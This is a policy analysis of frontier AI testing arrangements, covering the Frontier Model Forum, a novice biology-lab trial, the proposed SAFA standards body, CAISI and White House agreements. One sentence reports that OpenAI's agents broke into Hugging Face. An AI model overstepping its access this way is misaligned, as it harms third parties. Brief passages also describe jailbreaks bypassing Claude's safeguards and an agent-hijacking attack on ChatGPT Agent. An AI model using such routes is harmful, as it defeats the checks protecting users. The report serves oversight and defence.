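- threats, such as attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model
- capabilities of concern, including help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and a model's ability to act autonomously

By February 2026, members had shared security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*. The third category could cover test results, since a developer could warn the others that its new model had acquired a dangerous skill. But sharing is voluntary, so a member can withhold an awkward result. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) still saw a need for clearer frameworks and legal or other protections to encourage companies to share.

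The Frontier Model Forum has done more to create common tests than to run them. It works with the AI Safety Fund, which began making research grants in 2024. According to the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, the fund supported the development of SecureBio's virology questions, which OpenAI later used to test GPT-5.6 Sol. The fund also supported Nemesys Insights' set of about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats.

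The announcements the Frontier Model Forum lists from April 2024 to February 2026 cover new members, grants, safety frameworks and information-sharing, but no joint tests of members' unreleased models. The Forum therefore resembles SEMATECH, where chipmakers paid for shared research, more than INPO, whose inspectors examined each member's nuclear plants.

### A study that developers helped to fund together

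The Forum also helped to pay for a large trial of whether AI helps novices in a biology laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study was partly pooled, because the Forum is supported by industry and the rest of the money came from philanthropy, through grants from Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works to prevent pandemics, and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues do not report how much each funder gave.

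The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. It recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models and the internet. The other 76 could use the internet, but the organisers blocked their access to AI. The AI group could choose among models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off.

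Participants received goals and a stocked laboratory, but no instructions for the experiments. Three core tasks represented steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence: keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the share of each group that completed each task.

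| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production (core) | 18% | 12% |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% |

Only four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed all three core tasks, so the trial found no significant difference on its main measure. But it could easily have missed a moderate benefit. The team had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

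A later analysis of all the tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a small disadvantage) to 2.62 (a large benefit). The AI group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 experimental steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models offered at most a modest advantage, and that high scores on written tests can overstate practical help. They caution against treating the result as a worst-case estimate for newer models.

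Competitors could collaborate on this trial more easily than they could exchange unreleased models. Participants could switch between companies' models, so the trial did not rank them and no developer risked coming last. Staff from all six Forum members helped with the design or operations, while an outside team kept control. However, the trial could not show whether any one company's next model was safe to release.

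The researchers limited the funders' influence. The Forum had one of ten seats on an advisory board that reviewed the design and authorised publication. Funders could comment on aspects of the design but had no authority over it. The researchers also registered their main measure before the trial began, which made it harder to replace it later with a more convenient one.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, according to METR (2026), whose researcher helped lead it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. METR therefore suggests running such trials about twice a year, alongside quicker tests of each new model. At the same cost per trial, six developers splitting the bill equally would each pay about $630,000 a year.

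METR considers a shortage of skilled staff a greater obstacle than a lack of money. Most of a trial's costs are fixed, and adding another model is straightforward once the participants are in place. Developers therefore have a good reason to share a trial, but companies that paid nothing can also use the published results.

### How far developers can lead

Developers can do much of the early work themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic each used their own tests, which avoided a long argument over design. They needed no new institution, and Anthropic finished its testing within about two months. Using separate tests left them without a common standard, which a larger scheme would need. The Forum has helped to supply one in biology by supporting tests that several developers can use.

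Agreements take longer to broker when more companies are involved. The Forum took 20 months to get a voluntary agreement to share information, and an agreement to open unreleased models would be harder to reach. An outside team can solve part of the problem by running the tests, as Active Site did, but it still needs the developers' cooperation to switch off their safeguards.

Developers have the least influence over a rival that refuses to be tested. They can test its released models through the public interface, but before release the only penalty they can easily impose is embarrassment, which a company that expects a bad result may prefer to being tested.

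The Forum could in principle make joint testing a condition of membership. But a company that left would lose little if it could still read the published research and sell its models. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic helped found the Forum, yet in 2026 they began planning a separate standards body, which suggests they did not expect the Forum in its current form to fill this gap.

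## The Hassabis proposal and the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning goes back to *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, an essay published on 14 July 2026 by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Hassabis wanted the United States to create an organisation to test the most capable models before release, with most of the funding from industry and oversight from the federal government. By late September, the three companies were reportedly preparing to go ahead without the government. That would be a large change, because the financial regulator Hassabis used as his model gets most of its power from federal law.

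### What Hassabis proposed

Hassabis argues that AI capabilities are advancing faster than anyone's understanding of them, and that commercial and geopolitical competition leaves developers too little time to catch up. His proposed Standards Body could be a public-private partnership under federal oversight or a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-funded body that sets and enforces rules for its members. He wants it to have enough money to hire leading technical staff and buy computing power for large-scale tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. He doesn't say how many seats they would hold or who would appoint them, so it is unclear whether the companies could outvote them.

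The body would choose a set of benchmarks, and any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class". The rule would apply to models from any country, whether or not the developer published the weights. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

This is a simple way to decide who is covered, but it measures general ability rather than danger. A specialised biology model might score poorly on general benchmarks and still help an attacker. Hassabis also wants the body to update the thresholds as AI improves. If it raised them each time the best models got better, a model that needed a review one year could be exempt the next, though it was no safer.

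A covered model would go through the following steps:

1. The developer voluntarily shares the model with the body up to 30 days before release.
2. The body tests it for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and other high-risk fields. It also checks whether AI agents try to get around their safeguards or deceive people. Federal agencies and the US national laboratories help with tests that bear on national security.
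3. After release, the developer works with the body to fix any critical vulnerabilities that come to light.
4. Once the tests have proved effective, passing them becomes a condition of deploying a frontier model in the United States.

Thirty calendar days contain about 21 business days, so a developer that used the whole period would just meet the 20 business days that the AEF-1 standard describes as often necessary. But the proposal's "up to" 30 days sets no minimum, so a developer could share its model four days before release and still comply.

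Hassabis suggests updating the tests about every quarter and replacing those that have become too easy. Developers would help write them at first. Later, the body would write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model on the questions. Because the tests would change so often, a model tested in March and another tested in June would face different questions. To compare the two, the body would have to keep some questions constant or retest older models.

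The essay leaves several of the hardest decisions open, including what counts as a pass, what happens if a model fails during the voluntary stage and who decides when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among frontier developers if the danger were serious enough. That power would probably need legislation from the start because of the antitrust risk.

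Other chief executives proposed stronger or broader institutions. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Dario Amodei's aviation-style agency, which could block releases from its first day, and Sam Altman's international forum, which would certify countries as well as companies. All three proposals would apply only to the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe.

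### Where FINRA gets its power

Hassabis modeled his proposal on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private non-profit that oversees more than 3,000 US brokerage firms. Its authority comes from the Maloney Act of 1938, which let associations of brokers register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and regulate their own members under SEC supervision. FINRA took its present form in 2007, when the main brokers' association merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange.

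FINRA writes its own rules but has to file them with the SEC. The SEC publishes most proposals for comment and must approve them before they take effect, though some routine ones take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also change FINRA's rules on its own initiative.

FINRA's members fund it through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. Its board must have more public governors than industry ones, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank. They add that critics still worry about "composition drift", in which the public governors develop their own conflicts of interest and the board gradually loses sight of the public's priorities.

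FINRA can demand records and testimony from its members and punish those who refuse. It can fine, suspend, or expel a firm, or bar an individual from the industry. Because federal law requires most brokers to belong, expulsion usually puts a firm out of business. The SEC can review these penalties, and a firm can then go to court. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities through an expedited process before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The ruling suggests that a private body that can close a company needs a public body to oversee it.

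Government supervision can also protect self-regulators from antitrust claims. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the exchange's fixed commissions, because Congress had given the SEC authority over them.

Hassabis plans to start with voluntary reviews. Brokers also had no legal duty to join FINRA's predecessor until 1983, 45 years after the Maloney Act. But the Act let the association forbid its members from offering outside brokers better terms than they gave the general public. A broker that stayed out could therefore lose the discounts that professionals gave one another.

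A voluntary AI body could copy FINRA's board and fees, and write fines and expulsion into its membership contract. But it could not force a developer to join or to hand over records, and an expelled developer could go on selling its models. If members agreed to withhold business from a holdout, as the Maloney Act allowed brokers to do, they would risk an antitrust claim for organising a boycott.

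| | FINRA | Hassabis's proposal | SAFA, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government role | The SEC supervises it under federal law | Federal oversight, by an agency he does not name | None |
| Board | More public than industry governors | Includes independent experts and open-source representatives | Not reported |
| Money | Compulsory fees from members | Mostly from industry | Not reported |
| Can a company refuse? | Most brokers must join | At first, but later it must pass to deploy in the US | Yes |
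| Strongest penalty | Exclusion from the industry | Exclusion from the US market, in the later stage | Not set out |

### How the federal plan stalled

Three days after the essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that White House officials were reviewing a FINRA-style proposal that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop, according to Nguyen and colleagues.

The account of what happened next comes from unnamed people who spoke to The Information. The fullest retelling is in Chinese, in 李's *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. It says the White House considered a public-private regulator for AI and drafted an executive order, but the work stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia publicly opposed it. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, says the work stalled because the draft did not win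 enough support inside the administration. Both may be true, since the executives' opposition could have given sceptical officials a reason to resist.

Neither account describes the draft's terms, so it is unclear whether they would have made any test compulsory. An executive order alone could not have created an AI equivalent of FINRA. Congress had to pass a law to give the brokers' association its powers, and it would probably have to do the same for AI.

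According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), Zuckerberg argues against coordination on the grounds that developers already have strong natural incentives to move at a safe pace. Developers do lose customers and staff when their models cause harm, but some of the harm falls on others, as it did on Hugging Face when OpenAI's agents broke into it. A developer that bears only part of the damage has too little reason to prevent it, which is the problem Olson described.

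Huang called AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, without regulation that might slow innovation, ETV Bharat reports. His company, Nvidia, makes the chips that run the vast majority of AI systems, and he advises President Trump informally, according to eNCA's *AI giants pursue self-regulation as safety fears mount* (2026). On 14 September, Trump telephoned him on stage at a conference, and Huang thanked the president for "seeing through" the warnings about AI. These remarks show his position in September, but they don't prove that he stopped the order.

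According to 李, the White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government stepped in further. If so, the government gave the companies the job of brokering an agreement and kept open the possibility of acting later.

### What SAFA would do

The three companies were already talking before Amodei called for coordination on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, which also relied on unnamed sources. OpenAI has since confirmed the talks and credited the idea to Hassabis. Almost everything else about the plan, including its provisional name, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), comes from people familiar with it who were cited in The Information's 24 September report.

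李 lists four proposed functions:

- supporting third-party tests of models before deployment
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out the safety commitments they have already made
- certifying independent audit firms and auditors

The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself, or how it would divide the work with CAISI, the federal testing institute. CAISI already does some of this testing, but some members doubted that it had the resources to test increasingly complex models. They favoured adding more tests to those CAISI runs.

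It was also discussing candidates for chief executive, chair and scientific adviser, including Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration; Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden; Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state; and the investor David Friedberg. ETV Bharat reports that the companies had approached Krishnan and Prabhakar. According to 李, they had not formally approached some of the others, and it was unclear who was still being considered. The list draws on both parties, which suggests that the founders wanted a leader politicians would trust, and perhaps one who could reopen the discussion with the White House.

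The possible scientific advisers were Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject well, but either appointment could create a conflict of interest. SAFA might have to decide whether METR qualified as an auditor, and Christiano would advise on standards for OpenAI's models.

Membership was also unsettled. The working group did not expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round of evaluations, though it might include them later if their models became capable enough. SAFA would choose the benchmarks used to decide this.

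By early December 2026, the companies had not publicly announced the authority's launch, chief executive, members or charter, but they had joined other efforts to write standards. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* reports that the voluntary Accord six companies signed at the White House in September commits them to regular meetings on standards and best practices. In November, ten AI companies and six governments backed a "Paris call" that includes a promise to develop and follow common technical standards. OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, but Google had not, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

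Developers are also starting to act in areas where SAFA might have set the rules. When OpenAI announced its first embedded evaluators in November, critics said it had given them much less access than Altman had promised. OpenAI replied that no standards for such evaluations existed and that it hoped to help establish them, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). The longer SAFA takes to launch, the more likely it is to inherit practices that individual companies have chosen.

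### Design and money

SAFA's founders have made more progress on the design than on the other four tasks in joint testing. In Young's terms, Hassabis has acted as an intellectual leader. Two competitors adopted his outline within about ten weeks. But the reported functions do not include details that tests depend on, such as how much access testers need or which results should delay a release.

Neither the essay nor the reports give a budget, but the start-up cost is unlikely to stop three of the largest AI developers, which could afford a body much more expensive than INPO was at first.

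Critics worry about the influence that the money would buy. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded AI evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and could switch agencies if they disliked a rating. The agencies gave high ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

A single standards body would stop developers from choosing a more lenient examiner. But a founding company that could leave would still have financial leverage over the body. If three companies paid equal shares, losing one would cut SAFA's income by a third. A brokerage firm has no such leverage over FINRA, because it cannot leave without giving up most of its business and its fees are usually a small part of the total.

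In a submission to California's governor on 15 October, Anthropic suggested paying independent evaluators from a common state-run fund, according to a Russian report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026). This would weaken the financial link between developers and evaluators, because a developer could not punish an evaluator by withholding its fee. The fund would be a stricter arrangement than the one in the draft federal bill Anthropic proposed the same month, which would let developers pay their evaluators directly.

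A pooled fund can reduce an evaluator's temptation to favour one client, but it solves less of the problem when it pays for writing standards, because all the developers in the fund could prefer tests that are cheap and easy to pass. In its letter to California, sent five days after Anthropic's, OpenAI partly avoids this problem by asking the state to develop common evaluation standards with the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. If public bodies wrote the standards, SAFA could still certify auditors and organise tests without deciding what its funders had to prove.

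### Winning over companies outside the founding three

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic seem able to negotiate with one another without an outside broker, as Moravcsik's work on European treaties would predict. They have had less success with other companies. Aidan Gomez of Cohere opposed an antitrust waiver for the leading US developers and accused them of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, though he accepts that AI needs guardrails. 李 reports a similar worry that SAFA could raise barriers to competitors, particularly developers of open models.

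A safety standard can favour large companies even if its writers don't intend it to. Suppose preparing a model for review costs $5 million. That is 0.05% of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in sales, but 5% for one with $100 million.

Open models raise a further difficulty because anyone can download and run them. OpenAI acknowledged in its California letter that a developer cannot always shut down copies of an open model on other people's computers. A rule requiring developers to be able to switch off or repair a released model could therefore exclude open models even if they did well on every test. Such a rule has a safety justification, since nobody can recall a dangerous open model, but it would also protect companies that sell access to closed models, including the three founders.

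Hassabis answers some of these objections in his essay. He would exempt less capable models, give open-source representatives seats on the board and treat any developer as a "Frontier Lab" if its models met published criteria. The exemption would spare a start-up the cost of a review until its models could compete with the leaders' models. At that point, the leaders would also have the most to gain from a demanding standard.

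In the first round, however, SAFA might burden its founders more than their rivals. If it reviewed only the founders' models, Meta could release its own without waiting and still benefit if the tests increased public confidence in AI. But by the time SAFA covered Meta and others, the founders might already have chosen the tests, thresholds and staff. SAFA could reduce that risk by letting likely future members vote on the criteria before it set them.

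Cohere signed the Paris call alongside OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies Gomez had criticised. Signing required little of Cohere, because the call's commitments are general and it is unclear how anyone will enforce them. Still, it is a small sign that the disagreement is more about control than about standards, and that a smaller rival may accept common standards if governments take part and no group of competitors controls the process.

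### Getting access to the models

SAFA could help get tests run without running them itself. For example, it could require that certified auditors get at least 20 business days with a model and access to a version without its usual refusals. An auditor given less could cite the rule and decline to approve the test, which would give it more bargaining power than evaluators have now.

If SAFA ran the tests itself, it could compare the founders' models under the same conditions, but it would also have to guard several unreleased models at once. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a body with early access to every frontier developer's models would become one of the world's most valuable targets for espionage. They also note that no FINRA examination has produced information that was itself a national security asset, whereas an AI evaluation might show how to carry out a new kind of cyberattack. A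 private body would need security-cleared staff and an agreement with the government about such findings, so SAFA's founders would have to involve the government even if the government had no role in overseeing them.

Rapid releases also limit the time available for review. David Robinson, who recently resigned from a senior role in OpenAI's safety team, said in October that new generations of models now arrive weeks apart, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls for the industry* (2026). If a developer released a model every six weeks, a 30-day review would take up most of the interval. The developer would have to either release models less often or start the review before finishing the model, in which case the testers might examine a different version from the one released.

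### What a holdout would lose

SAFA is weakest at penalizing developers that refuse to comply. Stan notes that its enforcement powers have not been set out. SAFA could deny a developer a certificate or expel it, but unlike FINRA, it could not bar the developer from the market. Robinson called self-policing by the developers "no substitute for hard law". Senator Bernie Sanders also wants binding rules, arguing that technology leaders can't be trusted to keep their promises.

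Hassabis expects the title of Frontier Lab to carry prestige. But a developer would earn it through its models' scores on capability benchmarks, whether or not it submitted the models for safety tests, so the title would give developers no reason to take part in the tests. A certificate for passing the tests would be a stronger incentive, provided that customers cared about it.

Certifying auditors might give SAFA some influence over companies that do not join. On 3 December, the six companies that had signed the White House Accord, including Meta and Nvidia, agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. If the government or large customers accepted only SAFA-certified auditors, Meta would have to take SAFA's standards into account. But even if SAFA launches on schedule, the companies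 will probably choose their first auditors before it has certified any.

The main reply to the enforcement objection is that voluntary tests can prepare for a law by giving legislators working tests to adopt and developers experience of passing them. Hassabis believes compulsory testing "could quickly follow" once the tests had proved effective. The brokers' association waited 45 years for compulsory membership, and it had the SEC's support throughout. SAFA would have to persuade Congress to make testing compulsory, despite likely opposition from at least two of the country's largest technology companies.

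A voluntary body could also make a law seem less urgent. 李 reports that a person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up new institutions to respond to public worry, without necessarily solving the problem. The source is anonymous, but the chemical industry's experience with Responsible Care supports the concern.

### A design that separates the money from the standards

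Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy wrote their redesign in July, when they expected the White House to adopt some version of FINRA for AI. Nguyen was the chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi was the chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology. They think an industry-funded body could be a reasonable answer to the coordination problem, but only if it separates three functions that Hassabis would combine.

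| Function | Who would do it | Who would pay |
|---|---|---|
| Specifications, which define what "safe" and "tested" mean | Not named | Only sources outside the AI industry |
| Shared infrastructure, such as common testing tools | An engineering body such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks | AI companies |
| Evaluation of the models | Public-interest institutions, for example RAND together with the Center for Democracy & Technology | Not specified in detail |

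In a virology test, for example, a group with no industry money might decide how much help a model could give a novice before failing. Engineers paid by the developers would write software to put the same questions to every model in the same way. RAND, a research institution with long experience of classified work, might then run the test and interpret the result.

The separation would not by itself make the infrastructure neutral. Companies that pay for shared tools might build them around their own products, as Anthropic did with the software it used in its 2025 exchange with OpenAI. Developers outside the founding group would therefore need a way to check and correct the software.

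Nguyen and colleagues also propose that frontier developers commit both money and model access for several years, without being able to withdraw one while keeping the other. Access would include models that developers use internally but have not released. This would make it harder for a developer that disliked a result to shut evaluators out of its next model. Sensitive findings would have three levels of disclosure: public ratings, details for the developer alone, and classified information for the government. A small group with security clearance would use intelligence about threats to improve the tests, but the government would not write them.

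Unlike Hassabis, who would eventually require each frontier model to pass a test before release, they would certify a developer's processes and continuous monitoring, and describe early results as provisional. They consider the science too immature for a required test, because benchmarks quickly become too easy and a model can change after its test. A process certificate remains useful when a model changes, but a developer with good procedures can still produce a dangerous model. A scheme could require both a process certificate and model tests, and use the tests partly to check whether the developer's procedures work.

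The largest gap in the redesign is that Nguyen and colleagues don't identify a source for the independent money. Philanthropy has been unpredictable, and a government that asked the industry to go first may be reluctant to pay. The specifications might cost less than the evaluations, since they require experts more than computing. But if nobody outside the industry paid for them, developers would probably write them, which the design is supposed to prevent.

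The authors' strongest claim is that industry can fund and staff most of what is missing but cannot supply its own neutral convener. They say leaders in finance, energy and the AI companies admit this in private, but readers cannot check whether they do. All three authors work at think tanks, whose business includes convening, so they may be inclined to see a need for a convener.

The history of other industries gives the claim mixed support. US utilities founded INPO without a neutral convener, but INPO could be useful to them even if outsiders didn't consider its verdicts neutral. Euro NCAP needed the public to trust its ratings of competing carmakers' models, and its founders came from outside the car industry.

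SAFA's first months suggest that developers can bring a few rivals together without a neutral convener but struggle to win the trust of the rest. Gomez objects mainly to who writes the rules, and a convener with no product to sell could answer that objection better than Google, OpenAI or Anthropic can. Such a convener would do less to satisfy Zuckerberg, who rejects coordination by any private or public body.

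Nguyen and colleagues would have a coalition write the first draft, working with developers and the government. The coalition would include a defence research institution, a civil-society group, experts in measurement and a neutral convener, though they don't say who the convener should be. They assumed that the White House would receive the coalition's blueprint and build on it. Now that the executive order has stalled, the coalition would have to persuade the three companies to give up control of the standards while continuing to pay for much of the work. The companies might agree if doing so brought in Meta and the open-model developers, or if they expected Congress to impose something stricter.

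## Government testing institutes and voluntary agreements

The US and British governments already run the closest thing frontier developers have to a common tester. Since 2024, leading American developers have voluntarily given a federal institute early access to their models. A government that can get rival developers to agree to use the same tester is doing much of what an entrepreneurial leader does.

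### What a government can offer

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. The British institute is now called UK AISI. The American one became CAISI, and by October 2026 the Trump administration had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the president's preferred term for AI.

The institutes offer developers four things that a rival developer cannot. The first is secret knowledge. A company can check whether a model answers chemistry questions correctly, but it may not know which details of a weapon are hardest to obtain or which attack methods hostile states use. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes tests in classified settings, with advice from experts across the government through a task force called TRAINS.

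Taxpayers fund the government institutes, so a developer cannot threaten to take its business elsewhere after a bad result. The institutes also sell no competing models, so they don't have the conflict of interest that OpenAI has when it examines Claude. Because they test several companies' models, they gain expertise in comparing them.

The US government's leadership in joint testing is not purely entrepreneurial, because the government also buys AI, prosecutes companies and can ask Congress for new laws. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 Sol at the government's request, though it had no legal duty to. A private standards body making the same request would have had less leverage.

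### One test from agreement to report

The US institute signed its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. They were memoranda of understanding that covered research as well as testing, according to Wccftech's *Sovereign AI Plays Officially Arrive*. They gave the institute access to major new models before and after public release. One of the first models it tested was OpenAI's o1, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers.

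OpenAI gave the US and British institutes access to the full version of o1 before releasing it in early December 2024. Both institutes ran their own tests of the model's abilities in cybersecurity, biology and software development, and compared it with models already on sale.

In the American cyber test, o1 attempted 40 public puzzles that each involved finding a weakness in a practice system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. It solved 45% of them, compared with 35% for the best of the other models. It also solved three cryptography puzzles that none of the other models had solved.

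The institutes published their joint report on 18 December, about two weeks after the model's release. They warned that their time and resources had been limited. They did not judge whether the model was safe to release, which remained OpenAI's decision.

A month earlier, the same institutes had reported on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had released four weeks before the report. They found that publicly known jailbreaks got past the model's built-in safeguards in most cases. The two governments worked together on the tests of Claude and OpenAI's o1, but neither developer took part in testing the other's model.

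In 2025, CAISI staff discovered two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on the user's behalf, after its release. An attacker who combined the flaws with a trick that hijacked the agent could take control of it about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI, which fixed the flaws within one business day.

By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. According to NIST, developers often supplied versions with reduced or no safeguards. SecureBio needed this kind of access for its virology test.

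But CAISI then stopped publishing its findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. AP contrasts CAISI with the federal agency that crash-tests cars and publishes the data. The developer and the government may still learn a great deal from an unpublished test, but customers, smaller developers and outside scientists learn nothing from it and cannot put pressure on a company that did badly.

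### From the first agreements to the June order

On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. CAISI then had agreements with five of the leading developers, but the announcement did not mention Meta.

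The commerce secretary had made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. Four weeks later, on 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which gave the central decision about frontier models to the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency in the Pentagon. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their cyber capabilities.

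The text of the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI. Its parent institute appears only as the body through which the commerce secretary gives advice. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers could do three things:

- ask the government whether a model in development counts as covered
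- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners"
- help the government choose those partners, who would get the model early so that they could strengthen their defences

The order's wording can give the government a longer window than the 30 days before public release described in legal summaries such as King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security*. If a developer plans to give a model to trusted partners on 1 September and to the public on 15 September, the government could have it from 2 August, 30 days before the partners and 44 days before the public. Like Hassabis's proposal, however, the order sets no minimum.

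The president had planned to sign a broader order on 21 May. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that he postponed it after calls from his former AI adviser David Sacks and from technology executives. *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) attributes the delay to concern that the earlier version would make the United States less competitive. The order he signed bars its use to create a mandatory licence for new models. On social media, the White House denied conducting any oversight of AI models.

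### A framework the public cannot read

The White House finished its voluntary AI testing framework on 3 August but did not disclose the document, its measures or its starting date, according to Wang (2026), *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. The next day, officials presented it to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies, which agreed to it. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

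Nolan (2026) gives the most detailed account of the terms, based on unnamed sources and press reports, in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a risk to national security, though one person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. A group of officials, rather than one agency, would run each review.

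Developers would submit a model when it was nearly ready for launch, so testers would examine something close to what customers receive. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw at that stage has little time to retrain the model and may only be able to add filters or delay the launch.

During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logged everyone who used it, and the developer's employees would have limited access. This could reduce the risk from internal use, which many testing proposals don't address even though companies often use a model for weeks before they sell it. It would also burden the developer, whose staff would lose the use of their best model.

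Open-weight models, which anyone can download, appear to fall outside the framework. Their developers avoid a delay, but some fear that customers will prefer closed models that seem to have government approval. Leaving open models out is also hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Critics from different political camps objected to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which favours stricter rules, argued that a rulebook known only to technology companies does not protect the public. Adam Thierer of R Street, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which discusses how to strengthen the June order, bases its case for change on evidence that others can verify instead of faith in institutions.

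The government has good reason to keep some details of its testing secret. Developers could train their models on the NSA's questions, as they could on SecureBio's, and a published list of the most worrying cyber skills would help attackers. But the government could keep the questions classified and still publish who must be tested, for how long and what happens after a failure.

### The Accord and the Super Intelligence Force

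On 29 September, Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord. The president called it morally binding, but it has no legal force. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) lists its four commitments: to set up strong internal controls, create internal teams to run them, work with independent outside auditors and form an independent committee to supervise the teams.

Under the Accord, each company chooses and pays an auditor, whereas under the CAISI agreements, CAISI's own staff test the models of every developer it works with. No reported provision of the Accord requires two companies to use the same tests.

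| Arrangement | Companies | What they agreed to |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI agreements (August 2024 and May 2026) | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | Government tests before and after release |
| Framework under the June order (August 2026) | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the briefing | Voluntary government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners |
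| White House Accord (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceXAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a supervising committee |

In early October, Trump created the Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal work on AI and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. The other leaders include Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

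Clayton has no background in the technology industry, according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but he chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. The commission supervises FINRA, the model for Hassabis's standards body, so Clayton would know better than most officials how much of FINRA's authority depends on federal law.

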